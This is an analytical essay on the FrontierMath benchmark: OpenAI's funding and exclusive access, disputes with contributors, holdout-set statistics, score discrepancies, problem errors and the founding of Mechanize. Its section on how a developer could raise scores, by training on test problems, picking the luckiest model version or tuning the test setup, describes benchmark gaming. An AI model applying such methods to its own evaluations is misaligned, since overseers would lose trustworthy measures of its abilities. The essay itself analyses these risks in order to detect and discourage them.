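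Most of these terms are ordinary for commissioned work, since a client who pays for a set of problems usually expects to own and read them. Epoch also kept the freedom to test any company's model and publish the score, which is the most important freedom for an organization that evaluates AI models.

The clause on naming OpenAI is harder to defend, because OpenAI was both Epoch's funder and a company it studied. The clause could keep readers from learning about OpenAI's funding, which they needed to know to interpret the scores, though it could not change the scores themselves. Epoch's later condition of full editorial independence seems to rule out such a clause.

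Meyer wrote that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch to tell nobody until the day of o3's unveiling. Epoch says the contract gave OpenAI a veto over disclosure, that Epoch asked for permission before the November launch, and that OpenAI agreed before the December announcement. It does not mention any instruction tied to o3. Either way, OpenAI's funding became public on the day the company announced a record score, and outsiders can't tell whether that was planned. One commenter thought it might have been carelessness, since the late disclosure made OpenAI look worse than an early one would have.

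Besiroglu revealed the verbal promise about training in his LessWrong reply, but Epoch did not repeat it in its written clarification. Several people urged Epoch to get it in writing, and one offered to bet at even odds that OpenAI would refuse. One contributing mathematician was not sure a written version would help, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI had kept it, and companies sometimes train on data without noticing. Someone replied that a signed promise would at least expose OpenAI to legal risk if a whistleblower showed that the company had broken it. That seems right, and a written clause would have been little burden to OpenAI if it meant to keep its word.

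The promise was also narrow, because a company can use a test without training on it, for example to decide which of two experimental models is better. McAleese's post covers this use for o1 and o3 but does not commit OpenAI to anything for later models.

### Where Epoch's accounts differ

Besiroglu first said that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming its funder, and that OpenAI had access to much of the data. A few days later, Epoch wrote that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

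These statements can both be true because the contract kept OpenAI's name secret but allowed Epoch to describe the kind of sponsor. Besiroglu had written that Epoch told some mathematicians about funding from an AI company without naming it. But his first explanation suggested that the contract prevented more disclosure than it did. Epoch was free to say that the sponsor was an AI company, which was all that a mathematician unwilling to work for any AI company needed to know.

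The contract also cannot explain Epoch's delay after 20 December. Epoch could name OpenAI from that day but took another month to explain the ownership and access terms. It admits the delay but gives no reason for it.

It is less clear whether Epoch could have told contributors that an unnamed sponsor would receive their solutions. Besiroglu said the contract kept OpenAI's access secret, among other things. In its clarification, Epoch mentioned only that it needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. The contract may have barred Epoch from saying that any sponsor had access, or only from saying that OpenAI did.

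Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, gave a slightly different account in June 2025. He wrote that Epoch had been wrong to disclose "the OpenAI funding relationship" only to contributors who asked. Taken literally, this means some contributors learned that OpenAI was the funder, which Besiroglu had said did not happen. Sevilla probably meant that those who asked learned only that an AI company was paying.

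The accounts of the holdout set are harder to reconcile. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath "with the exception of a unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set", which he said let Epoch independently verify a model's abilities. At about the same time, Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch was "currently developing" such a set and could not vouch for o3's score until it had tested the model. Epoch supported Glazer on the timing in its clarification, writing that the set's 50 problems were still being finalized.

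Besiroglu may have been describing a separate set of problems that Epoch and OpenAI had agreed on but not yet finished. He said that OpenAI fully supported the plan, and Epoch may already have chosen some of the problems. But in January 2025 Epoch could not yet use the set to verify anything, and a reader of his reply would have thought it could.

Both men were also wrong, or at least unclear, about what OpenAI would see. Besiroglu called the set "unseen", and Glazer said that Epoch would be able to test o3 before OpenAI had any exposure to the problems. A few days later, Epoch announced that OpenAI would get the problem statements but not the solutions. Paul Romer, an economist who won a Nobel prize in 2018, compared these accounts in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and called the messaging "muddled". He argued that a company with the problem statements could pay mathematicians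 to solve them, so the holdout set was an illusion. He also thought that OpenAI had duped Glazer.

Romer makes a good point about the statements, but the confusion does not show that anyone meant to deceive. Colleagues may just as easily have answered angry questions on different websites before checking what the contract said. The confusion did have an effect. On 26 January, after the clarification, the AI researcher Jason Rute defended Epoch partly because it still had a set of problems "OpenAI has never seen".

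Epoch never resolved another discrepancy over who paid for the holdout set. According to the contractor who raised the issue, Besiroglu wrote on X on 20 December that the set had independent funding. In January, Epoch said that OpenAI owned the holdout problems because it had commissioned them. Both statements could be true only if someone else paid for problems that OpenAI owned, which would be an odd arrangement.

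### Were the contributors misled?

Epoch's critics made several complaints, and people who agreed with one often rejected another. The best-supported complaint is that contributors did not know whom they were working for. Carina Hong, a Stanford mathematics PhD student, said that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly told her they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. TechCrunch reported that she added that most were "not sure they would have contributed had they known".

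Six people out of more than 60 is a small group, and Hong did not say how she found them, so this does not show how common the feeling was. But Epoch acknowledged that many contributors "were unaware of these details" and that it should have told them systematically.

Some contributors worried about AI risk and would not have wanted to help a leading developer if they had known about OpenAI's funding. Others might have asked for more money, since people often accept a lower fee from a nonprofit than from a company like OpenAI. Mathematicians' customs probably made the omission more misleading. Joseph Myers, who works on a shared library of formal mathematics, pointed out that mathematicians normally acknowledge research grants in their papers, and that anyone can look the grants up. A mathematician who saw no funder named in the FrontierMath paper could reasonably have assumed that no company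 had funded the work.

One contributor, a mathematician, wrote that an industry sponsor had been obvious to anyone "reading between the lines" and that OpenAI was the natural guess. The remark was a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, an essay that a critic of the arrangement posted soon afterwards. The mathematician drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it, and was later glad to have stayed. This helps Epoch a little, because it shows that contributors could work out roughly what was going on. But it also shows that the sponsor mattered, since one contributor nearly withdrew over it.

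People disagreed about whether Epoch kept quiet on purpose. Some suspected that it feared losing contributors. Others replied that Epoch had only about 20 employees with different jobs, and that whoever recruited the mathematicians might never have seen the contract. Sevilla's later admission weakens the second explanation, because if Epoch told the contributors who asked, whoever answered them knew about the funding. There is no direct evidence that Epoch decided to mislead anyone. Still, silence was convenient, because Epoch had agreed to deliver 300 problems and needed mathematicians to write them.

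Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, felt misled by how Epoch had described the difficulty of FrontierMath. In the online discussion *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), he wrote that he had been "tricked" into telling the journal *Science* that mathematicians were finished if AI could get anywhere on the problems. OpenAI then announced a score of 25%, and about a quarter of the problems turned out to be at olympiad or undergraduate level. Buzzard called the affair a publicity stunt, though he said he was not looking for an apology. His complaint would stand even if Epoch had disclosed OpenAI's funding from the start.

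Rute thought people were being "way too hard" on Epoch. He agreed that it had made a huge mistake and doubted the project would ever fully recover, but believed Epoch was sincerely trying to put things right. He also admitted that, as an AI researcher, he had his own conflicts of interest.

### Was it wrong for the funder to have access?

Another objection is that the arrangement was unfair to other AI companies. Epoch had presented FrontierMath as a private test, but of the companies taking it, only OpenAI could study the questions. Romer compared OpenAI to a rich student who gets advance copies of the exam and help preparing the answers. Epoch conceded in a June 2025 post that the arrangement "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models".

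Rute replied that people had been trusting AI companies in similar situations for years. Many well-known mathematics benchmarks are public, so any company could train on them, and outsiders mostly accept the companies' word that they try not to. Google reports results on benchmarks that it shows to nobody. On this view, FrontierMath was no worse than other tests, and in some ways better.

That is true of the risk of cheating, but it doesn't address fairness. A public benchmark gives every company the same chance to cheat, and companies don't present their private benchmarks as neutral. FrontierMath carried the name of an outside organization while one company had an advantage that readers did not know about. Myers preferred the method of the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a competition whose organizers run the models offline on problems that they use only once and never give to the developers.

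Commenters who thought the benchmark worthwhile generally accepted both OpenAI's money and its access. One commenter on the essay saw no problem in a safety organization taking funding from an AI company, as long as it didn't claim otherwise, and thought Epoch could not easily have kept the whole test to itself. Getting the best performance out of a model can be expensive. OpenAI had reportedly spent around $400,000 on another benchmark, ARC, which is trivial for OpenAI but as much as two or three researchers' salaries at Epoch. If companies run the test themselves, Epoch gets results that it could not afford to produce.

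This is a reasonable defense of giving companies access, but not of giving it to only one. Another person wrote that OpenAI's funding and its access to the solutions weren't a problem, and that the only real fault was hiding them. I think most of the discussion came close to this position, including the critical essay, which still called FrontierMath extremely valuable.

### Did the benchmark help OpenAI improve its models?

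The last complaint came from people who want AI to progress more slowly. AI researchers improve a model largely by trying many changes and keeping the ones that raise its scores, so a good, hard test is useful to them even if they never train on it. If Epoch had kept FrontierMath to itself and tested only finished models, OpenAI would have learned one score per release. With its own copy, OpenAI could test small experimental models as often as it liked. The essay suggested a more specific use, checking a second model that grades each step of the first one's reasoning, but did not claim that OpenAI had done this.

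OpenAI's undisclosed funding looked like a betrayal to some contributors, who had thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI abilities. Epoch had not described FrontierMath as a safety project, but contributors could naturally assume it was one because of Epoch's origins in effective altruism and AI safety.

Defenders answered that the effect was probably small. They argued that OpenAI could have held back some of its own training problems for testing, or hired mathematicians directly, which might have taken only a little longer. They also pointed to the short time between the start of work on the problems in September and the announcement of o3 in December. One commenter accepted that the benchmark might speed up AI slightly, but thought informing the world about AI's abilities mattered more.

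Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much the benchmark helped the company. Epoch says it is neutral on AI progress, so it does not need to show that the benchmark had no effect. But it declared that neutrality only in June 2025, after the contributors had done their work, and any who disagreed with it should have had the chance to refuse to take part.

### Has Epoch kept its promises?

In January 2025 Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. But when people on LessWrong asked about a planned benchmark of computer use, an Epoch employee said only that their "best guess" was that it would stay private and under Epoch's control, and stressed that this was not a public commitment.

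In June, Sevilla committed Epoch to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and giving AI companies "equitable access", either by publishing the benchmark or by offering access to any company for a fee. He also wrote that Epoch would not release a benchmark without clearly naming its funders.

| Benchmark | Owner | Funder named | Access for AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | Presumably OpenAI, which commissioned it | Yes | OpenAI only, for part of the set |
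| FrontierMath: Open Problems (pilot, then full launch in July 2026) | Epoch | Yes | Any company that pays |
| FrontierMath Erdős (September 2026) | Public problems and code | No sponsor named | Open to everyone |

Tier 4 is a set of 50 especially hard problems that OpenAI had commissioned by January 2025. Thirty mathematicians finished writing the last of them at a weekend meeting in Berkeley that May. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, participants signed a nondisclosure agreement, communicated only through the messaging app Signal, and could earn $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini failed to solve. The article does not describe what Epoch told them about the sponsor, but OpenAI's role in FrontierMath had been public for months.

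Epoch disclosed the funding this time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* states that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Tier 4 does not meet the June standard on ownership or equal access, but when Sevilla made those promises, he said it was part of the old arrangement. So Epoch did not break its word, but it exempted the project that critics had most reason to worry about.

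The disclosure is weaker elsewhere on Epoch's site. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the main page for the benchmark, includes the line "This project is supported by OpenAI", which is hardly more informative than the December 2024 footnote. The line does not mention the exclusive access.

On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 more removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch's client list for the same year includes OpenAI, for a "FrontierMath Data Audit". The audit was probably connected to the corrections. On the page about the new version, Epoch repeats that OpenAI funded the benchmark but does not mention the audit. Changing answers or removing problems can change how companies compare, so readers of the scores would want to know if one of those companies had paid for the review. Epoch disclosed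 the contract in its client list, where few of those readers will look.

In 2026, Epoch and Google DeepMind evaluated DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath. This is mildly reassuring because it shows Epoch using its right to test OpenAI's competitors on problems that OpenAI owns. But Google could not see the private problems without OpenAI's written consent, so the two companies were not on equal terms.

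The clearest example of Epoch applying its promises is FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. Epoch's announcement of the 14-problem pilot opens by naming Schmidt Sciences as the pilot's funder. The problems are public, but Epoch sells access to the verifiers, programs that check whether a proposed solution works. It has committed to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". If a verifier accepts a solution, the buyer must tell Epoch and the mathematician who contributed the problem.

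The design also removes much of the old worry about leaks, since nobody can leak the answer to an unsolved problem. By the end of July 2026 the collection had grown to 50 problems, of which AI had solved three, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

OpenAI still has an advantage in practice. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only organization that had bought the verifiers when the full version launched. A company with the verifiers can check thousands of attempts automatically, while anyone else has to email a solution to Epoch and wait. Other companies could have bought the same access, so this arrangement is much fairer than the one in 2024. But Epoch uses the proceeds to pay for creating the benchmark, so OpenAI is again helping to fund it.

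FrontierMath Erdős is more open. Epoch has published its 68 problems, all unsolved and posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, along with the code for running the test, so no company needs permission or has to pay. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) names no sponsor, which is fine if there was none.

Epoch also did not say in the announcement who paid for the computing, or what OpenAI asked for in return for early access to GPT-6 Astra. Epoch tested a pre-release version of the model, then gave only that model many extra attempts with larger budgets. All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official test. Epoch may have paid the whole bill, since it had its own money for computing, including the $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving that July. Sevilla's earlier worry about confidentiality agreements did not come true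 here, at least for the scores, because Epoch reported that Astra had solved only two of the 68 problems in the official test.

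## Could OpenAI's access have changed the FrontierMath scores?

OpenAI could have used its access to FrontierMath to raise its models' scores, but the published results do not show that it did. Epoch AI has compared some OpenAI models' performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with their performance on problems whose solutions Epoch kept back. The comparisons make large-scale cheating very unlikely for those models, but they involve too few problems to rule out a modest boost. They also don't cover the 25% score that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024, which started the argument.

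### Three ways access can raise a score

A company that has the problems can train a model on them. Each FrontierMath problem has a single answer that a program can check, often a whole number, so a model that has memorized the answer gets the point without doing any mathematics. The company can do this training without the written solutions by letting the model attempt each problem many times and reinforcing the attempts that end in the right answer.

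Test questions do leak into training. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied 20 benchmarks and found that some base models (models trained on text but not yet trained further) could reproduce complete questions and answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for those examples, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. Anyone can download the base models they studied, but outsiders cannot run the same check on OpenAI's leading models because OpenAI does not release them for download.

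A company can also use the problems to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it has ten versions that would each solve 25% of such problems on average, and it tests them all on the same 250. The best could be expected to score around 29% by luck alone, and the company might release that one. This method can also favor a version that really is better at FrontierMath problems but no better at other mathematics.

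The last way is to tune the test setup without changing the model. The setup includes the instructions, the tools the model can use and how long it may work. Epoch's standard setup lets the model run Python code and stops it after one million tokens. A company could allow far more tokens, or collect twenty answers and submit the most common one. If it has the problems, it can try many setups and report the best result.

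OpenAI's verbal promise covered only training, and Nat McAleese's public denial covered more, but only for o1 and o3.

| Use of the problems | Verbal promise | McAleese's statement on o1 and o3 | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on them | Covered | Covered | Much higher scores on problems OpenAI has seen |
| Choosing between versions | Not covered | Covered | Very little, since a better version does better on all the problems |
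| Tuning the setup | Not covered | Unclear | A test that Epoch runs in its own setup |

Access also gave OpenAI a simpler advantage, because it could run the whole test itself and decide which result to announce.

### The gap between OpenAI's scores and Epoch's

| Model | OpenAI's score | Epoch's score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Over 25% (December 2024) | About 10% (April 2025) |
| o3-mini | 32% | 11% |

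Epoch published its o3 result on 18 April 2025, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the model had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated. That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had stated the condition for its higher score. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in December 2024 that o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", where test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. OpenAI's chart also included a lower figure, close to the one Epoch later measured, though most people remembered the 25%.

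Epoch AI says it was not involved in OpenAI's tests of o3 and o3-mini. It suggests the gap between OpenAI's scores and its own may exist because OpenAI used a more powerful setup, used more computing power, or tested the models on a different set of problems. An early version of FrontierMath from November 2024 had 180 problems, while Epoch's tests used 290.

The different set of problems cannot easily explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 were among the 290, and o3 solved none of the other 110, it would still have scored about 16%. The score could fall to 12% if the 45 included all ten problems that Epoch left out of its tests because it later made them public. Both assumptions are extreme. For o3-mini, the first calculation gives about 20%, against the 11% that Epoch measured.

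Most of the gap therefore probably came from differences in computing power and test setup. In November 2025, Epoch raised its token limit tenfold because more and more models were exceeding it. Its o3 test seven months earlier had used the smaller limit. According to BusinessGhana's article, OpenAI's 25% also came from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the one the company released.

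Setup and computing can change a model's score a lot. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that splits a problem among several AI agents, which check one another's work. The system solved 48% of the problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest section, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it mostly runs on, solved 19% by itself. Google more than doubled the score without training a new model. The ratio between the two scores is about the same as that between OpenAI's and Epoch's figures for o3.

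OpenAI may have designed its o3 setup for mathematics in general, or it may have adjusted the setup while watching the FrontierMath score. The published figures would look the same in both cases.

According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on the problems and Epoch graded the answers. Independent grading stops a company from grading its own answers generously, but the company still controls the setup.

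OpenAI's and Epoch's more recent scores agree better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives GPT-5.4 Pro 50% on Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark. Epoch also measured 50%, though OpenAI may have been quoting Epoch's score.

### What a holdout set can reveal

A model that has memorized solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI has seen than on the holdout set, whose solutions Epoch withheld. If the two groups are equally hard and the model hasn't memorized anything, the scores should differ only by chance.

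The difficulty is that chance alone can produce quite a large difference. Take 250 seen problems, 50 withheld problems and a model that would solve 25% of either kind. The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error of the difference:

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points

Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors, or about 13 points here, only about one time in twenty, so a smaller gap could easily be luck. If the model scored 27% on the seen problems and 17% on the withheld ones, Epoch could not tell whether the model had gained anything from OpenAI's access. A larger holdout set would help only a little. With 150 problems in each group, the standard error would be 5 points, so Epoch could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more.

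This test is good at catching wholesale memorization, which would push the seen score far above the withheld one, but poor at catching a company that picks the highest-scoring of several versions. In the example with ten equal versions, luck added about 4 points to the winner's score, much less than the 13 points Epoch would need to notice a difference.

OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Epoch withholds the other 53 solutions. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch withholds both for the other 20. The Tier 4 holdout set is smaller but stricter, because OpenAI cannot hire mathematicians to solve problems it has never seen.

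Epoch tests OpenAI's models through OpenAI's own servers, and has sometimes typed the problems into the ChatGPT website by hand, so even the withheld statements reach OpenAI's computers during each test. They stay secret only if OpenAI does not keep and study them. Epoch seems aware of this risk. It tested DeepSeek's V3.2 model through another company, Fireworks, "for data security". It could do that because DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download and run, which OpenAI does not do with its leading models.

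### How OpenAI's models did on the withheld problems

Epoch has published this comparison for at least three OpenAI models.

| Model | Section | Score on seen problems | Score on withheld problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

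On Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" (doing well on the seen problems but less well on new ones).

The conclusion is fair, but the result is a little odd. If the two groups were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. GPT-5.4 Pro showed a similar gap, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives a smaller one in the same direction for GPT-5 Pro. These three related models took the same 48 problems, so their results aren't three separate tests. The withheld problems were probably easier for these models, which would make the comparison much less useful. Access could have raised the score on the seen problems from, say, 15% to 25% without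 anyone noticing, because the withheld score would still be higher.

Epoch could mostly settle this with results it already has. Google's and Anthropic's models have been tested on the same problems, and neither company had the solutions. If Google's models also scored 30 points higher on the withheld problems, the gap would reflect difficulty. If they scored 40 points higher, OpenAI's models would look suspiciously strong on the problems that weren't withheld. The three posts give separate scores for the two sets of problems only for OpenAI's models, although one also reports tests of Google's and xAI's.

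The low scores on the seen problems are in some ways better evidence than the gap, because they require no assumption about difficulty. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.2 Pro heavily on the 28 solutions it had, the model should have solved most of those problems, however hard they were, but it solved five. This rules out wholesale memorization, though OpenAI could still have gained a problem or two.

After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by Joel Hass, who studies geometry and topology, he suggested a harder version. The model solved that too, which it could not have done by recalling a memorized answer. This is only one problem, but changing the question is a good way to test for memorization, even when the developer has seen the original.

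On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems OpenAI had access to than on the withheld ones, as you would expect if access had helped. Epoch says the gap is not statistically significant, which is consistent with a rough estimate of the standard error, about 7.6 points. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 points in favor of the withheld problems to 25 points in favor of the others.

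That range is wide enough to affect comparisons between companies. If the 42% were GPT-5.4 Pro's real ability, OpenAI's access would account for 8 points of its overall score of 50%. In OpenAI's table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scores 43.8% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 36.9%. So an effect too small for Epoch to detect could have put GPT-5.4 Pro ahead of Opus 4.7, though nothing suggests that it did.

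### How companies without access have scored

Google has set several records on FrontierMath without access to the private problems. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reported scores of 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, both records at the time. Google paid for that evaluation, but Epoch kept editorial control. GPT-5 Pro then beat Deep Think on Tier 4 by one problem, a difference Epoch called not statistically significant. Epoch later measured 19% on Tier 4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the highest score until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%.

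In May 2026 Google reported another record, a 48% score on Tier 4 by its AI co-mathematician. Google again hired Epoch, and the *AI co-mathematician* paper explains how they kept the test blind. Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and the developers neither saw the problems nor watched the system work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no system had solved before, but missed two that others had solved.

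Google's score is not directly comparable with GPT-5.4 Pro's 38%. Google's system had 48 hours for each problem and no limit on tokens, so it probably cost more to run than the systems Epoch had tested before. But Google's record shows that a company did not need access to the private problems to get the highest score. Google also could not adjust its setup to problems it had never seen, a safeguard that OpenAI's tests of o3 lacked.

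Google had also built its own test of 100 unpublished research problems from professional mathematicians and used it to measure the system's progress. OpenAI could have done the same, which supports the argument that FrontierMath was more a convenience for OpenAI than an ability it could not have bought elsewhere. But OpenAI got the problems about a year and a half before Google published its result, when good tests of this kind were scarcer.

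### The faulty problems

Errors in FrontierMath's problems were a much larger flaw than anything known about OpenAI's access. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Its corrected version, released in June, dealt with errors in 42% of them. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

Epoch AI had been far too optimistic about errors in its own benchmark. When it argued that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. Some of the problems that looked too hard for AI probably contained errors.

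The errors offer a way to check whether OpenAI had trained on the answers, because a model that had memorized the key would gain points by repeating its wrong answers. About a third of the problems had fatal errors, and a model that solved those problems correctly would usually be marked wrong, so without memorizing the key it could hardly have scored much above two thirds on the old version. The highest score in OpenAI's table was below that, at 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3.

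Correcting the answers should also have hurt the score of any model that had learned the wrong ones. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, says that scores rose and the rankings stayed broadly similar. This is mild evidence against training on the answers. Epoch could strengthen it by publishing how often each company's models gave the old, wrong answers. A model may make the same mistake as a mathematician without having seen the answer, so comparing OpenAI's rate with Google's and Anthropic's would be more useful than looking at OpenAI's rate alone.

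The way Epoch finds errors can temporarily favor one company. In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems. It regraded old answers to one and reran the other on every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only OpenAI models gained points. Epoch treated all companies alike, but mistakes tend to surface when a strong model's answers conflict with the answer key, and in this case that model was OpenAI's. The larger review in 2026 should have reduced this problem because it covered the whole benchmark.

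### OpenAI's data audit

Epoch AI gives only a title and a year for the data audit that OpenAI paid for in 2026. It does not say what the audit covered, what it cost, or whether it was part of the review that led to the corrected version.

The most important unknown is whether OpenAI's staff or models looked at the withheld problems. If they did, the holdout sets are no longer much use for testing later OpenAI models. In June, Epoch AI still wrote that OpenAI had access to "a subset" of the benchmark, which suggests that OpenAI had not received all of it.

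It would also help to know whether OpenAI had a say in which problems Epoch removed. Dropping a problem that a company's models fail raises their score, even if there is a good reason to drop it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 remaining private problems. If the seven removed problems had stayed and Astra had failed them all, it would have scored 83%. That is a worst case, and removing broken problems improves a benchmark. But a client with models in the ranking should not help decide which problems are broken, and Epoch could easily say whether OpenAI did.

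OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and says the model "saturates" the tier. OpenAI's access to the solutions cannot explain this result unless the audit revealed the withheld ones. Epoch withheld 20 problems and removed seven, so at least 13 of the withheld problems should have remained. Astra missed only one problem in the whole set, so it must have solved at least 12 of the withheld ones. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5* now lists the best Tier 4 score as 100%, against 22% for that older model. With the top scores so close to perfect, the tier can no longer separate the best models, so any advantage from access to it now matters much less.

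### What outsiders can and cannot know

Outsiders can be fairly sure that OpenAI did not train the three Pro models on the solutions it had seen in bulk, because the models failed too many of those problems. They can also be sure that OpenAI's 25% score for o3 was not comparable with Epoch's 10%. The 25% could still be accurate, but nobody independent had checked it when OpenAI announced it, because Epoch did not run the test and had not finished its holdout set.

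The scores don't establish whether OpenAI used the problems to choose between model versions or to tune its setup. They are consistent with McAleese's denial, but a holdout set of 50 problems could not have disproved it. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a record of every internal FrontierMath run and the reason for it.

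## What did the founding of Mechanize by Epoch staff show?

In April 2025, Epoch AI's co-founder and associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, and two other Epoch researchers launched Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Donors worried about AI risk had paid for much of the founders' research at Epoch, so some people in the AI safety community saw the launch as a betrayal. The episode is strong evidence that Epoch was not quietly working to slow AI down, but much weaker evidence that its research was biased. It also exposed gaps in how Epoch handles staff with outside business plans.

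### Who left and who invested

Besiroglu founded Mechanize with Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. The company announced on 17 April 2025 that it would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". It measured its market by the wages it hoped to replace, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

In June of that year, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Besiroglu and "three other employees" had left to create Mechanize, while most reports mention three people leaving. Both counts can be right if a fourth employee joined Mechanize without being a founder, though Sevilla named only Besiroglu. Epoch had about 20 employees, so it lost roughly a fifth of its staff.

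Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left Epoch by the launch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so". For some weeks, then, Epoch's associate director was also running a company with outside investors and a commercial interest in AI progress. Sevilla's post does not mention the overlap or what the two men worked on during it.

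Mechanize's investors included Nat Friedman, Patrick Collison (who runs the payments company Stripe) and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. 智东西's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese report, also lists Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive. *AI Startup Mechanize Aims To Replace All Professional Roles*, a summary of a *New York Times* interview with the founders, adds Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

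Friedman had also paid for the pilot of FrontierMath, Epoch's best-known benchmark, and he later stood to profit from a company started by staff he had funded. There is no sign that he received anything improper from the pilot. He may have got to know Besiroglu's work through it and decided to back him. But critics who thought Epoch was a training ground for a startup could cite his investment as evidence.

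### What Mechanize has done since

Mechanize builds reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces for training AI models. According to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, each environment consists of a prompt, a working codebase and a grader, a program that decides whether the model did the job. The model might have to add a feature or find a bug. The developer uses the grade as a reward, so training strengthens whatever behavior earned a good grade.

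An environment of this kind is almost the same as a benchmark. Both need a realistic task and a reliable way to score it, and the main difference is whether the developer uses the score to measure the model or to train it. Mechanize's engineers reportedly take about a week to build each task, and spend most of that time making the grader fair and hard to cheat. Anyone who had worked on benchmarks at Epoch would have had useful experience for this work.

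| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil announce Mechanize |
| June 2025 | Epoch publishes its reply to critics |
| April 2026 | Mechanize raises $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million |
| May 2026 | Mechanize releases GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch |
| August 2026 | Business Insider reports that Google is negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion |
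| September 2026 | Business Insider reports that Google has completed the deal |

The founders chose software engineering as the first job to automate, partly because a program can grade code. In the spring of 2026 Mechanize described its customers as "the leading AI labs" without naming them. It said it did not train models itself and had no plans for consumer products.

The Google deal is the best documented. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google wanted a non-exclusive license to the technology and some of the staff, because its coding agents lagged behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposed $1.5 billion included licensing fees and pay, so it was not a purchase price for the company. The final terms are unclear. According to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), citing Business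 Insider, Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August, and more than a dozen Mechanize engineers have moved there too. Mechanize continues under a new chief executive.

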